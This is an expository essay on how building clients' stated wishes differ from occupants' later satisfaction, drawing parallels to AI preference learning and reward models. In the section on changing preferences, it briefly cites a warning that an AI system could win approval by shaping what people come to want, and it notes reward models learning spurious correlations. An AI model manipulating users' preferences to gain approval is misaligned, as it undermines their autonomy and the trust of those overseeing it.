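# Stated Design Wishes and Lived Satisfaction as Evidence of What Users Want

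## Wishes, satisfaction and welfare

People who commission a building say what they want before it exists. Once it is built, researchers can ask the people who live or work in it how satisfied they are with it. Both are evidence of what people want from a design, and they often disagree. Architects and building researchers have collected both for decades, recording wishes in design briefs and satisfaction in studies of occupied buildings. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar problem, because they train those systems on what users ask for and on how people rate the answers.

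Suppose a household that rents a city flat asks an architect for a large detached house. It wants a big yard, more space and the admiration of family and friends, much like the home buyers described in the University of Basel's news release *Home ownership leads to less happiness than expected* (2022). Once the house is built, the family moves in expecting to rate life there 8 out of 10. Five years later, they rate it 6. This example exaggerates the size of the error, but the direction is realistic. In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest Upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2022) followed 839 German home buyers through an annual survey and found that they overestimated their life satisfaction five years later by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

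The request for a large detached house is a stated wish, meaning what a person says they want before living with the result. The 6 is lived satisfaction, which is how people rate a thing during or after living with it. The family's welfare is different from both, because it is how well their lives go for them. The wish and the rating are evidence about welfare, but both can fail to reflect it. Suppose radon, an odourless radioactive gas, seeps into the cellar and raises the family's risk of lung cancer. Neither the wish nor the rating reflects this risk, because the family never thought of radon and cannot smell it. Or suppose they moved so that a grandmother could live with them. They may rate the house lower than the flat because it is noisier and more tiring, and still be right that the move was good for the family.

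### Decision utility and experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or displeasure of living through it. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Later economists used it for whatever a person's choices reveal. They dropped the older sense because they thought that nobody can measure another person's pleasure, and that nobody needs to, since a rational person who wants pleasure already chooses whatever brings the most of it. The paper rejects both reasons.

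Their illustration is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives a painful electric shock whenever the patient takes out the toast. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and does not care which toaster to use, so the two have equal decision utility but different experienced utility. An observer who watched only the choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

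A family buying a house may never have lived in a large detached one, and people buy too few homes in a lifetime to learn much from the last. When the family asks for a big garden, the weight it gives the garden in its decision rests largely on what Kahneman and colleagues call predicted utility, a belief about how having the garden will feel.

It is tempting to treat the 6 as a direct reading of experienced utility. It isn't quite that. Kahneman and colleagues built experienced utility up from single moments. Write u(t) for how good or bad the moment t feels, with zero for neutral. They then made three assumptions about the total value of a stretch of life: adding a neutral period leaves it unchanged, making any moment better never lowers it, and replacing one part with a better part raises it. Given some technical conditions, they proved that the total must rank stretches of life in the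 same order as

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where v is a function that never decreases, with v(0) = 0, and turns the felt quality of a moment into a value that one can add up. For the house, this would mean summing every breakfast, commute and hour of mowing over five years, each counting for as long as it lasted. A person answering a survey question does nothing of the kind.

In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues review, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. People in this and similar studies judged an episode by its worst moment and its end, and largely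 ignored how long it lasted. As Kahneman and colleagues point out, these episodes were brief and the subjects were passive, so the same pattern may not hold for five years in a house. But people's later judgment of an experience can clearly differ from how it felt at the time, and they base their next choice on that judgment.

Kahneman and colleagues also limit their analysis to cases where someone has made a separate value judgement that experienced utility is a relevant standard for the outcome. That judgement is easy for a toaster and mostly easy for a house, though it is harder for the grandmother's room.

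### Briefs, evaluations and reward models

Architects work from a brief, which Americans call a program. The term refers both to the document that sets out what a building must provide and to the process of producing it. The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA, 2020) defines the brief in its *Plan of Work* as "detailed requirements for the design and management of the project". It covers the client's desired outcomes, sustainability targets, quality aspirations and a schedule of rooms and spaces. The family's schedule might list four bedrooms and a study, and one of their desired outcomes might be that the children play outside. The client's side compiles the brief. On larger projects, the client who pays often won't use the building, so the American Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) distinguishes the "client-owner" from the "client-users" and urges the owner to let the users take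 part.

A post-occupancy evaluation, or POE, is a study of how a building works for its occupants once it is in use. In a 2003 chapter on the Usable Buildings website, Adrian Leaman of the British firm Building Use Studies reduces it to two questions, "How is a building working?" and "Is this intended?". Vischer (2001), in *Post-Occupancy Evaluation*, defines it more loosely, including both whether the building has met expectations and how satisfied its users are. Under RIBA's narrower definition, a POE determines whether the building has achieved the outcomes in its brief or later design targets, and even the most thorough kind should ideally finish by the end of the third year of occupation. These definitions can give different results for the same house, because it can meet its brief in full while its occupants regret moving in.

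Preference learning means training an AI system to act on an estimate of what people want, which developers infer from requests, choices or ratings. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions. Second, they collect people's judgements about which of several answers is better, and use them to train a reward model, which scores an output by predicting how much people will prefer it. Third, they have the language model produce many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective". RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on problems whose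 answers a computer can check, but developers still rely on preferences for style and for subtler qualities that are hard to quantify.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the question behind the reward model as which of two responses to the same prompt better fits human objectives. A rater who answers it is somewhere between the family making its wish and the family giving its verdict after five years. The rater has seen the responses, so they no longer have to guess what they will look like, but they have not yet acted on them. Their position is closest to the family's on the day they get the keys. The rater may also be a hired labeller who will never use the response, in which case the gap between client-owner and client-user returns.

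Several recent papers object to relying on such immediate ratings. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption, that people's preferences during a conversation are a good guide to what will do them good in the long run, and argues that training on it risks favouring instant gratification. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes measuring delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. The worry is reasonable, but researchers need to measure how often users' ratings at the end of a conversation differ from their ratings a month later. The answer probably depends a good deal on what the user wanted, such as a recipe or advice about a divorce.

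### Why a finished design disappoints

The family expected its satisfaction to be 8 but rated it 6. This two-point gap is a forecasting error, the difference between how satisfied people expect to be and how satisfied they turn out to be. The term is slightly misleading, because the family may have been right about itself. At least four things could explain the gap.

The wish may have been a bad forecast. The family thought it would love the garden, but none of them likes gardening. People seem to be poor at predicting what they will like. Kahneman and colleagues cite two experiments in which participants had ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music repeatedly for a week and failed to foresee how their liking for it would change. One cause Kahneman and colleagues propose is that people judge a lasting state by the change into it. The family, for example, pictures moving day but not the fourth winter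 of heating bills. Some bad forecasts are unrelated to taste, as when the family always knew it hated driving but guessed wrong about the traffic. Odermatt and Stutzer distinguish false beliefs about what will happen from false beliefs about what one likes, and note that researchers know much less about the latter.

Somebody may also have recorded the wish badly. The family asked for "space" and meant distance from the neighbours, whom they had heard through a wall for ten years. But the brief specified 220 square metres of floor, and the house stands three metres from the next one. RIBA advises clients to use pictures of similar projects where they can to convey their aspirations for quality, because pictures do this better than written statements, which suggests that written briefs lose much of what clients mean. More is lost when the users are absent and the owner guesses what they want.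 In either case the preference was sound, and the 6 is not evidence against it.

The building may not have delivered what the brief required, often for lack of money. When the desired spaces cost more than the client has, WBDG lists three options: cutting or postponing some of the space, spending less per square foot, or both. Designers also depart from a brief on purpose, when they find a better way to the same end or when the shape of the building forces a room to change size, and RIBA has a procedure for agreeing and recording such departures. A family that asked for quiet bedrooms and got thin windows cannot tell from the result whether it was right to want quiet.

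The people may have changed, too. The children who were going to play in the garden are now sixteen and want to live near a bus stop. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if preferences change over time, an AI system that aims at a snapshot of them may misrepresent what a person is committed to in the longer run. The paper also warns that a system could win people's approval by shaping what they come to want, a risk with only a faint parallel in architecture.

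This last case is hard to distinguish from a bad forecast. A family that forgot its children would grow up forecast badly, but a family whose younger child unexpectedly needs a specialist school in the city did not. Adaptation, the fading of a change's effect on satisfaction as people get used to it, is also hard to classify. The pleasure of a spare room may wear off without anyone's values having changed. Kahneman and colleagues report that people tend to underestimate how far they will get used to things, so most disappointment of this kind counts as bad forecasting.

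So only a bad forecast can be an error about one's own preferences, and not all bad forecasts are errors of that kind. An investigator cannot tell the cases apart from the score alone, because any of them can produce a 6. The investigator also needs the original wish in the family's own words, the brief, and some measurement of what the builder built. Leaman recommends organising the brief under the same headings as the later evaluation, so that people can follow each target through to the finished building, but admits that evaluators rarely get a say at the briefing stage.

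All four have counterparts in AI. A user can ask for something that will not help. A reward model can learn a spurious correlation in the comparisons instead of what people liked about the better answers, so that their wish is badly recorded. Lambert lists a bias related to answer length among the known problems. The system can do the task badly, and the user can want something else by the time the result matters.

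### Acting on what someone else wants

Anyone who has to act on what another person wants must decide how much weight to give stated wishes and how much to give lived satisfaction. For example, an architect whose new client asks for a large detached house may know that earlier clients with the same request ended up with a satisfaction score of 6. If a wish were only a forecast of satisfaction, the architect could weigh it by how satisfied those earlier clients were, leaving out houses that went wrong because of the brief or the builder.

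Kahneman and colleagues argued that their results weaken a common argument for letting people choose for themselves, that people generally know what is good for them. They did not conclude that someone else should choose. They thought a sounder argument rests on the value of freedom and the risk that those with the power to coerce will abuse it. On that view, a wish is partly a prediction, which other people's experience can outweigh, and partly a decision that belongs to the person who makes it. The architect can tell the family about the earlier clients and ask whether anyone in the house likes gardening, but a low average score does not justify designing something smaller without telling them.

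## How a design brief turns wishes into a specification

Before an architect can weigh a family's wishes against the experience of earlier clients, someone has to find out what those wishes are and write them in a form a builder can price. Wishes get lost in this process. The family wanted "space", meaning distance from its neighbours, but the brief recorded it as floor area.

### Peña's five steps

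The best-known American method for preventing this comes from the architect William Peña, who developed it with two colleagues at the firm Caudill, Rowlett and Scott in the early 1960s, according to WBDG. HOK's *Problem Seeking* (2012) is the fifth edition of a handbook that Peña first published in 1969, before HOK acquired the firm. Its main rule is that programming, the American word for briefing, comes before design and stays separate from it. A programmer finds out what the problem is, and a designer starts sketching a building to solve it only after the programmer has finished.

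The programmer works through five steps. The questions below are HOK's, and the answers are what the family might have given.

| Step | Question | The family's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What does the client want to achieve, and why? | Children who play outside; nights without the neighbours' noise |
| Facts | What do we know? What is given? | Two children, a narrow plot, a fixed sum of money |
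| Concepts | How does the client want to achieve the goals? | A yard in view of the kitchen; bedrooms on the quiet side |
| Needs | How much money and space? What level of quality? | Four bedrooms and a study, ordinary finishes |
| Problem | Which conditions matter most, and what direction should the design take? | Keep the bedrooms quiet although the next house is close |

Interviews supply most of the material for the first three steps. For the fourth, a feasibility test, HOK recommends work sessions in which the programmer checks the information with the client and presses for decisions. The designer and the programmer write the problem statement together, because the designer starts from it. If someone had done this for the family, the brief would have recorded that they wanted "space" to keep out noise. Anyone who translated "space" into floor area would then have had to explain how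 that would keep the noise out.

In practice, HOK admits, programmers frequently have to start from a list of spaces and a budget, and ask about goals afterwards. Clients arrive with a solution, as the family did when it asked for a large detached house, and the programmer has to work back to the purpose. HOK calls the method a "heuristic process and not an algorithm" and accepts that even good programming may find the wrong problem.

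HOK also expects programmers to "separate wants from needs". The needs in the fourth step are amounts of money, space and quality, rather than judgements about what matters to people, so in practice a want becomes a need largely because the budget can cover it. If the family would like five bedrooms and can pay for four, it has to say whether the fifth matters more than the study. This is useful discipline for a client spending their own money. When someone else decides what counts as a need, they can easily get it wrong, as Chilean housing officials did with water heaters.

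Schermer, writing about how to teach programming, objects that problem seeking emphasizes "narrow, wishful futures" over long-term strategy. The family's brief has this fault, since it describes the household in the year of the move. HOK sorts all information under function, form, economy and time, and time includes the changes a client expects, but somebody still has to think to ask what the children will want at sixteen.

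### Who gets asked

The client who commissions a building doesn't always use it, as when a ministry commissions a barracks. Zimring and Rosenheck (2001), in *Post-Occupancy Evaluations and Organizational Learning*, recount that the researchers who first studied occupied buildings wanted to represent the "nonpaying" client, meaning the people who use a building without commissioning it. In the 1970s the US Army Corps of Engineers took this up on a large scale, combining briefing based on users with evaluation of the results. It produced some 19 design guides for buildings ranging from barracks to music and drama centres. Such a guide brings earlier soldiers' experience into the next brief, but it doesn't replace asking the soldiers who will move in.

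Facilities managers are another source of information for the brief, because they hear the complaints about existing buildings. *Briefing from a facilities management perspective*, which draws on a literature review, a brainstorming session and a questionnaire survey, argues that a facilities manager with the right skills is a natural choice to write the brief. But the survey found little sign that facilities managers take part in briefing. They may not see it as their job, or may lack the skills for it.

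Designing Buildings' *Dynamic briefing for building design* cites work from 2002 that found that briefing in Britain left out some relevant parties, and that those who took part communicated poorly and handled changes in requirements badly. Peter Barrett and Catherine Stanley's 1999 study of briefing led to similar advice. *IT Tools and Support for Improved Briefing*, by Bouchlaghem, Rezgui and colleagues, lists the study's five areas for improvement: empowering the client, managing the dynamics of the project, involving users appropriately, building the right team and using suitable ways of visualising the design.

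### From words to numbers

Someone then has to turn the answers into quantities. An architect can convert "four bedrooms" into areas fairly easily, but "a pleasant street" is much harder. Zimring and Rosenheck describe how Disney has a team of 40 industrial engineers who study, among other things, how many visitors can pass along a street of a given width while it still feels "pleasantly crowded but not oppressive". Disney can then set the width of a new street from the number of people it expects at the gates. This works because Disney can watch millions of visitors in streets it has already built. A family building one house has no comparable observations, so its architect has to guess how many decibels count as "quiet".

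Most organisations rely on records of earlier projects. The British companies that Bouchlaghem and colleagues studied kept databases of standard information and used them to produce documents for each new project, including room data sheets. A room data sheet lists the requirements for one room, such as its area, temperature, lighting and fittings. Reusing old data saves time and supplies requirements that clients forget to mention, but a client who says nothing about a room may get what the last client wanted.

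People also fail to mention things because they have always had them. The family's flat is two minutes from a bus stop, so nobody thinks of buses when the architect asks what they want from a house. Bouchlaghem and colleagues point out that even a full transcript of what people say in a briefing meeting omits gestures and body language, and they suggest keeping any pictures that people discussed alongside their comments. Durosaiye, Hadjri and Liyanage (2019), in *A critique of post-occupancy evaluation in the UK*, add that users' perceptions may not translate easily into a designer's language.

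Designers can also struggle to make themselves understood to clients. According to Bouchlaghem and colleagues, some of the people who have to approve a brief cannot read engineering drawings, and many have to decide on matters outside their own field. The family may sign a plan that shows a three-metre gap to the next house and only grasp what three metres looks like when the walls go up.

### When the brief closes

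The architect has to stop collecting wishes at some point. Bouchlaghem and colleagues asked their industrial partners, who included an airport operator, a retailer and several design and engineering firms, to define briefing, and the partners could not agree. Consultants wanted it to end early and at a definite point, so they could charge for any later change. Clients wanted it to stay open until construction was almost complete, so the building would fit what their organisation needed by then.

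Barrett and Stanley's definition favours clients because it extends briefing through the whole project. Bouchlaghem et al. adopted a similar definition, adding that briefing should include others with a stake in the building and that someone should confirm with them what they meant. Bouchlaghem and colleagues propose fixing the brief in stages, leaving each decision open until the last responsible moment. For a house, this would mean deciding its position on the plot before laying the foundations and choosing the kitchen tiles much later. The most expensive decisions still come early. Tzortzopoulos et al., in *Clients activities at the design front end*, cite an estimate that briefing and design determine at least 80% of costs.

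This conflicts with Peña's rule that design should wait until the program is complete. HOK compares a designer who starts earlier to a tailor who cuts the cloth without measuring the customer. The comparison works only if clients' wishes, like a customer's measurements, stay the same during the work. If the family finds out what it thinks about open kitchens only by looking at a drawing of one, nobody can finish the program until someone draws. Peña's rule does help keep people from focusing on an attractive early sketch and losing sight of the purpose. Pictures of existing buildings might avoid both problems, since they let clients react to something without committing the designer to it.

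There is little evidence about which approach works better. Bouchlaghem and colleagues drew on a literature review and practice in the partner companies, and did not compare briefs with finished buildings. *Evaluating the client briefing problem* reports a trial of three briefing techniques in a university design studio. It concludes that no single technique is likely to be best in every situation, but the trial measured the opinions of student architects, who would not live in the buildings they designed.

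One British scheme, Soft Landings, keeps the designers involved for three years after the users move in. Durosaiye and colleagues report that the collaboration starts at the briefing stage and that the full service added less than 0.25% to construction costs. They found hardly any published accounts of what happened to the scheme after its pilot, and note that smaller projects may not be able to afford it.

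### Asking why

Means-end interviewing, also called laddering, is a way of finding the purpose behind a solution that someone names. Marketing researchers used it first, and Dutch housing researchers adopted it around 2000. The idea is that people value a feature for what it does for them, and value that benefit for the sake of something more general. The interviewer asks why a feature the person prefers matters to them, then asks why that answer matters, and continues until the person has no further reason to give.

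The mother wants the family's big yard so that the children can play outside. She would have to go with them to a park, but at home she can cook while they play. That matters to her because evenings are short and she wants everyone to eat together before bedtime. When asked why she wants that, she says that being together is what a family is for, and the questions stop there. Her answers have moved from an attribute of the house, through the consequences of having it, to a value. The father may instead want the yard for barbecues, and the barbecues so that his friends can see how well the family has done.

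The architect now knows that the mother cares less about the size of the yard than about what she can see from the stove. This allows a small yard outside the kitchen window and rules out a large one behind the garage. Her last answer, taken as the brief, would hardly limit the design. It may even count against the house, because the family would lose more evenings to a longer drive to work than they gained from the yard. The most useful answers are usually the middle ones, which are general enough to allow other solutions and specific enough to rule some out.

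In laddering, someone who has to answer "why?" four times in a row may make up a reason to be polite. Even honest answers only explain why someone wants a yard, not whether the children will go outside once they have it. An AI assistant that asks a clarifying question before starting a task is using a short version of laddering, with the same limits.

### Asking people about the building they already have

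In a pre-occupancy evaluation, researchers question people before anyone designs their new building or refits their old one. Zimring and Rosenheck list the term among several that researchers proposed for a broader practice in which evaluation feeds into briefing. Researchers can ask people how they find the building where they already work, so the answers rest on experience. A questionnaire covering every part of the building also brings out things people would not think to request. The family, for example, would never have listed the bus stop as a wish but would have given it a high score.

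Dávalos Quevedo, Luna Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-occupancy evaluation*, tried two ways of surveying employees on one floor of an office building in Dortmund, Germany, before a redesign. In March 2023, 56 of the 60 employees invited (93%) completed an online questionnaire that took about 15 minutes and was open for a single day. In June, the researchers put QR codes on every desk and at the entrance to each office, and for three weeks anyone could scan a code and rate the room as often as they liked. They received 168 responses, but participation declined over time.

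Both surveys found low satisfaction, especially in the open offices, and satisfaction with the acoustics was below the midpoint of the scale in both. They differed on details that would matter to a designer. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with the office's materials was above 3 in the single questionnaire and about 2 in the continuous one. The single questionnaire combined the comfort of desk and chair in one rating, which was above 2. The continuous one rated them separately and showed that the desk was the main problem, with a score below 1.5.

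These differences can't be attributed to timing alone, because the wording and format also changed. The second survey asked for reasons only when someone gave a low score, which would tend to make those answers more negative. The researchers couldn't tell which responses came from the same person, so a few annoyed people may have been counted many times. All three single offices produced little or no feedback, probably because anyone who complained there would have been easy to identify.

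The study is also inconsistent about what people disliked most. Its abstract ranks personal control lowest in the single questionnaire and acoustic privacy lowest in the continuous one. The detailed results, however, list acoustic privacy among the lowest items in the single questionnaire and single out desk comfort and personal control in the continuous one. A designer could still reasonably conclude that the open offices needed better acoustics and that people wanted more control over their surroundings. The single questionnaire is better for learning what the whole staff thinks and the QR codes for locating a problem in a particular room, but neither could show whether employees would like what the company built next.

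### The bathtub and the water heater

Around 2000 the Chilean government gave poor families a single subsidy towards a new home and set minimum standards for what the home must contain, including a water heater. Elemental, a practice founded by the architect Alejandro Aravena and two partners, set out to house about 100 families who were squatting on half a hectare near the centre of Iquique, a coastal town. *From Shelter to Equity* (Cook and Boyer, 2017), a case study based partly on interviews with the founders, puts the budget at 7,500 US dollars per family for both land and building. That could not pay for a whole house of decent quality, so Elemental built half a house for each family, concentrating on the parts that are hardest for families to build themselves, and left the rest to them.

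In its workshops, Elemental offered families pairs of things that cost about the same and asked which they would rather have, instead of asking them to describe their dream homes. One pair was a bathtub and a water heater, which cost around 300 dollars, and the families chose the bathtub. Elemental also met different groups separately so that people could disagree with their neighbours and relatives.

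In DW's *Aravena* (2016), Aravena says 99% of families voted for the tub because they could not afford the gas to run a heater, while a water subsidy let them use the tub from the first day. Cook and Boyer say instead that families usually sold the heater to raise cash and bought another when they had more money, whereas a tub was nearly impossible to add later. They add that parents could bathe a baby in a tub but not in a shower stall. According to Open Oregon's teaching text *Incremental Housing & Accessibility in Architecture*, Aravena said in the 2011 documentary *Urbanized* that developers almost unanimously favoured the heater, and that the future occupants wanted a private room to bathe in.

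The accounts also differ on where the choice was offered. Cook and Boyer set it in Iquique, whereas Open Oregon sets it at Lo Barnechea in Santiago, and ELEMENTAL's own page on the film *Urbanized* also links the segment to Barnechea. ELEMENTAL may have offered the same choice more than once. The various reasons are compatible, but Aravena gave the 99% figure in an interview, and none of these accounts includes the count behind it.

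Some politicians objected that it was inhumane to build homes without heaters, and Elemental sent them to talk to the families. Aravena told DW that comfortable middle-class people take it for granted that they can pay for heating. Here the experts held the unspoken assumption, and asking the users exposed it. The families also had little to forecast, since they knew from experience what they could spend on gas. The family that wanted a big yard, by contrast, had to imagine a way of living it had never experienced.

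Cook and Boyer report that within two years many of the families had extended their homes, at an average cost of 750 dollars, and that the homes were by then worth an estimated 20,000 dollars each. Those figures suggest that half a house was a good investment, but they don't show whether the tub was the better choice. Cook and Boyer give no satisfaction ratings from the families after the move, so we can't tell from their account whether the families were later glad of their choice.

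Aravena told DW a second story, about Constitución, a Chilean city that an earthquake and tsunami had largely destroyed in 2010. Elemental had a hundred days to plan the reconstruction, and the planners were thinking about the next tsunami. Residents replied that it might be 20 or 30 years away, while rain flooded the city every year and its public spaces were poor. Aravena thought they were right. The residents knew about the rain from years of living with it, but the planners still needed tsunami experts to estimate how likely another tsunami was and how high the water would rise, because the protection the city needs depends partly on both.

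## How satisfaction is measured after people move in

To learn whether the families in Iquique were later glad to have their bathtubs, someone would have to go back and ask them. Researchers have surveyed the occupants of hundreds of other buildings, mostly workplaces, and have developed standard questionnaires.

A questionnaire is usually only one part of a POE. Elsayed, Pelsmakers and colleagues (2023), in *Post-occupancy evaluation in residential buildings*, reviewed 32 studies of homes in the European Union. The evidence in such studies comes from people, through surveys, interviews and walks around the building, and from instruments and meters that record things like temperature, humidity, air quality, noise, light and energy use. A sensor can detect carbon monoxide that nobody can smell, and an occupant can explain why the windows stay shut in July. But Elsayed and colleagues found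 that researchers chose and reported their methods so inconsistently that the studies are hard to compare.

### The Probe studies and their questionnaire

A British project called Probe made buildings easier to compare by using the same few methods in each one. The name stands for "Post-occupancy Review Of Buildings and their Engineering" (Cohen, Standeven and colleagues, 1999, *Probe Strategic Review 1999*). Between 1995 and 2002, the team published surveys of twenty recently completed buildings in a journal for building services engineers (Bordass and Leaman, 2004, *Probe*). Each study combined an occupant survey with an assessment of energy use and sometimes a test for air leaks. The team named every building, so readers could look up the design and judge the results themselves.

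The occupant survey came from Building Use Studies (BUS), Adrian Leaman's firm, which first used it in 1985 in a study of "sick" buildings. According to Building Use Studies' *BUS occupant survey method*, researchers usually hand out a paper form in the morning and collect it the same afternoon. The standard version is two pages long, and the firm can report results on up to 65 variables, including comfort, health, noise, furniture and how quickly someone responds to a complaint. Clients may add or drop questions but must keep a core of ten ratings so that their building can be compared with others.

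Most answers are a number from 1 to 7. These are some of the scales, with the answer a contented occupant would give.

| Item | 1 means | 7 means | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort overall | Uncomfortable | Comfortable | 7 |
| Temperature in winter | Too hot | Too cold | 4 |
| Artificial light | Too little | Too much | 4 |
| Glare from sun and sky | None | Too much | 1 |
| Unwanted interruptions | Not at all | Very frequent | 1 |

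A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Building Use Studies gives the example of an unnamed building where 47 people rated the summer air from 1 (dry) to 7 (humid). More than half chose 4, but six chose 1, and the average was 3.47. The average for the firm's British benchmark buildings was 3.74, also on the dry side, and this building was at the 26th percentile. Its occupants therefore rated their air as drier than occupants did in about three-quarters of the benchmark buildings.

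According to Usable Buildings, BUS benchmarks usually draw on the 50 buildings studied most recently, so a building's ranking can change even if its occupants' opinions of it don't. The firm also surveys whichever buildings its clients bring to it, and there is some evidence that these are better than the norm. A building that scores "average" may therefore be a little better than a typical building.

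The Center for the Built Environment (CBE) at the University of California, Berkeley, runs a larger survey online. *A Web-based POE Tool for Measuring Indoor Environmental Quality*, by Zagreus, Huizenga and Arens, presents it as a quick and cheap way to collect occupants' opinions of their workplace. In 2020, Lindsay Graham, Thomas Parkinson and Stefano Schiavon reviewed two decades of its results, covering more than 90,000 respondents from about 900 buildings. officeinsight's *Research Design Connection* reports that 68% were satisfied with their workspace. Respondents were most satisfied with how easily they could interact with colleagues (75%) and with the amount of light (74%). It also reports that 54% were dissatisfied with sound privacy, 39% with the temperature and 34% with the noise level.

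*Lessons learned from 20 years of CBE's occupant surveys* (2021) points out that most post-occupancy evaluations measure only comfort and satisfaction with the surroundings, although buildings also affect people's health and social lives. This matters if the aim is to learn about welfare, because a family could answer every question about temperature and noise without mentioning that the grandmother can now live with them.

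### The forgiveness score

Two-thirds of the CBE's respondents were satisfied with their workspace, although more than half disliked its lack of sound privacy. British occupants show a similar pattern. In *Assessing building performance in use 4*, Leaman and Bordass (2001) measured the share of occupants who gave one of the three worst ratings on the scale to at least one aspect of heating, cooling, lighting, ventilation or noise. The share averaged 86% across the British buildings in the BUS records and was 65% even in the best buildings.

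People seem to rate a building as a whole more highly than its parts. Leaman and Bordass, in *Are users more tolerant of 'green' buildings?* (2007), measure this difference with a score they call forgiveness. They divide a building's average score for overall comfort by the mean of six other scores: temperature in summer and in winter, air in summer and in winter, lighting, and noise.

Suppose the occupants of an office rate it 3.5 for summer temperature, 4.0 for winter temperature, 3.7 for summer air, 4.1 for winter air, 4.7 for lighting and 4.0 for noise. The mean of these six ratings is 4.0. If the same people rate their overall comfort at 4.4, the forgiveness score is 4.4 ÷ 4.0 = 1.10. A score above 1 means that the occupants rated their overall comfort higher than the mean of the six ratings.

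The average across 177 British buildings was 1.09. Air-conditioned buildings averaged 1.05 and naturally ventilated ones 1.15, which Leaman and Bordass take as a sign that people put up with more discomfort where they can open a window. They describe occupants as "satisficers", Herbert Simon's word for people who settle for what is good enough. In their experience, people are more tolerant of a building if they like the design, understand how it is supposed to work and get a quick response when something goes wrong.

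Overall and detailed ratings can lead to different conclusions about a whole class of buildings. Leaman and Bordass compared conventional buildings with green ones, whose briefs had set environmental goals. The green buildings did better on ten of the twelve summary ratings, including overall comfort, health and image. Only eight of the 21 detailed ratings showed differences that chance was unlikely to explain, and on two of those the green buildings did worse, with more glare from the sun and more background noise. Someone who had asked only the summary questions would have recommended green buildings without learning about the noise or the need for better blinds.

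The name "forgiveness" can mislead, because the ratio can exceed 1 when nobody has forgiven anything. The formula weights the six ratings equally, but occupants may not. If they care most about light, and the light is good, they will rate their overall comfort above the plain average without making any allowance for faults. Their overall rating may also reflect things the six ratings leave out, such as their chairs or the view. The size of the ratio depends on how the scale is numbered. If the points ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would give the office above 3.4 ÷ 3.0 = 1.13 instead of 1.10. An office with 2.2 for overall comfort and 2.0 for the parts would also get 1.10 on the original scale, although its occupants are much less comfortable.

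*Unforgivable* (Healey, 2013) describes a small Brisbane office whose forgiveness score made its staff look more content than they were. The building had a high environmental rating and its tenant was a conservation organisation, so both the building and its staff seemed likely to produce tolerant answers. Its score was 1.06, higher than those of 62% of the buildings in the Australian database, but all six ratings used to calculate it were below the database's median. When Healey interviewed eleven of the staff, they talked mostly about the air conditioning, which kept breaking down in summer and blew cold air at them in winter. One said "we're never comfortable inside the building", and another said that designing buildings like this was not the answer.

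An overall rating therefore reflects how much different things matter to people, so it is a better guide than the detailed ratings to whether they would rather stay or leave. But because it also reflects any allowances they make, it is a poor guide to what an architect should do differently, and if the family rates its house 6, its architect still needs to ask about the bedrooms.

### Wanting an apartment and living in one

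BUS and the CBE survey people about buildings they already occupy, usually without asking what they had wanted beforehand. In *Why is Housing Always Satisfactory?*, Jansen (2012) studied both wishes and experience, using data from House Buyers in Profile, a regular Dutch survey of what future home buyers want. In spring 2008, interviewers approached 5,579 people from households with at least a standard income, and 3,000 (54%) agreed to a telephone interview.

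Respondents described their current home and the one they would prefer. They then rated 23 aspects of housing, such as "apartment", "rental house", "three rooms" or "a living room of 40 square metres", from 0 (extremely unattractive) to 100 (extremely attractive). They rated almost every aspect whether or not it described their own home. Jansen based the main analysis on the 1,074 people who said they would move if they found a home that met all their needs, because they were the most likely to feel a gap between what they had and what they wanted.

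For each aspect, people can then be sorted by whether they had it and whether they wanted it. These are the average scores for an apartment, with the number of people in each group.

| | Lives in an apartment | Lives in another type of home |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers an apartment | 81.4 (59 people) | 74.9 (309 people) |
| Prefers another type | 38.2 (20 people) | 15.8 (464 people) |

People's scores for apartments differed more by whether they wanted to live in one than by whether they did. Among apartment residents, those who wanted to live in an apartment gave scores 43 points higher than those who did not. Among people who lived elsewhere, the difference was 59 points. Apartment residents also gave higher scores than people who lived elsewhere, by about 6 points among those who wanted an apartment and 22 points among those who did not.

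The other aspects followed much the same pattern. Six of the 23 had too few people in some groups for a statistical test. In all 17 others, people who wanted the aspect rated it higher than people who did not, after Jansen corrected for age, income, gender, household size and paid work. In 14 of the 17, people who had the aspect rated it higher than people who lacked it, whether or not they wanted it. The three exceptions were a living room of 40 square metres and back gardens 5 and 15 metres long.

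In seven cases there was also an interaction: the effect of having something depended on whether the person wanted it. In all seven, as with the apartment scores, experience made more difference to people who did not want what they had. Jansen used a lenient threshold, counting an interaction if the probability of getting one that large by chance was below 10%. But chance alone would produce only one or two such results in 17 tests.

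Jansen concludes that people nearly always find their housing satisfactory because they want something close to what they have, and because they appreciate what they have even if they would prefer something else. The second reason involves adaptation. Someone who reluctantly moves into an apartment gets used to it, and the dislike fades. Jansen suggests that people in homes they did not want need a mechanism like this to suppress their discontent, which would explain why experience makes more difference to them.

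### Did they adapt, or were they different to begin with?

The interviews can't confirm the adaptation explanation, because the interviewers spoke to each person only once. Nobody knows what the 20 reluctant apartment dwellers thought of apartments before they moved in.

Reluctant apartment dwellers may never have disliked apartments as much as the people who avoided them did. For example, 100 people might all prefer a house, but ten of them rate apartments 40 and the other ninety rate them 13. When money is tight, the ten take an apartment, and the ninety rent a small house further out or stay with their parents. Without anyone having changed their mind, a researcher who then telephones all 100 will find that the apartment dwellers rate apartments 27 points higher than the others do, which is a larger difference than Jansen found.

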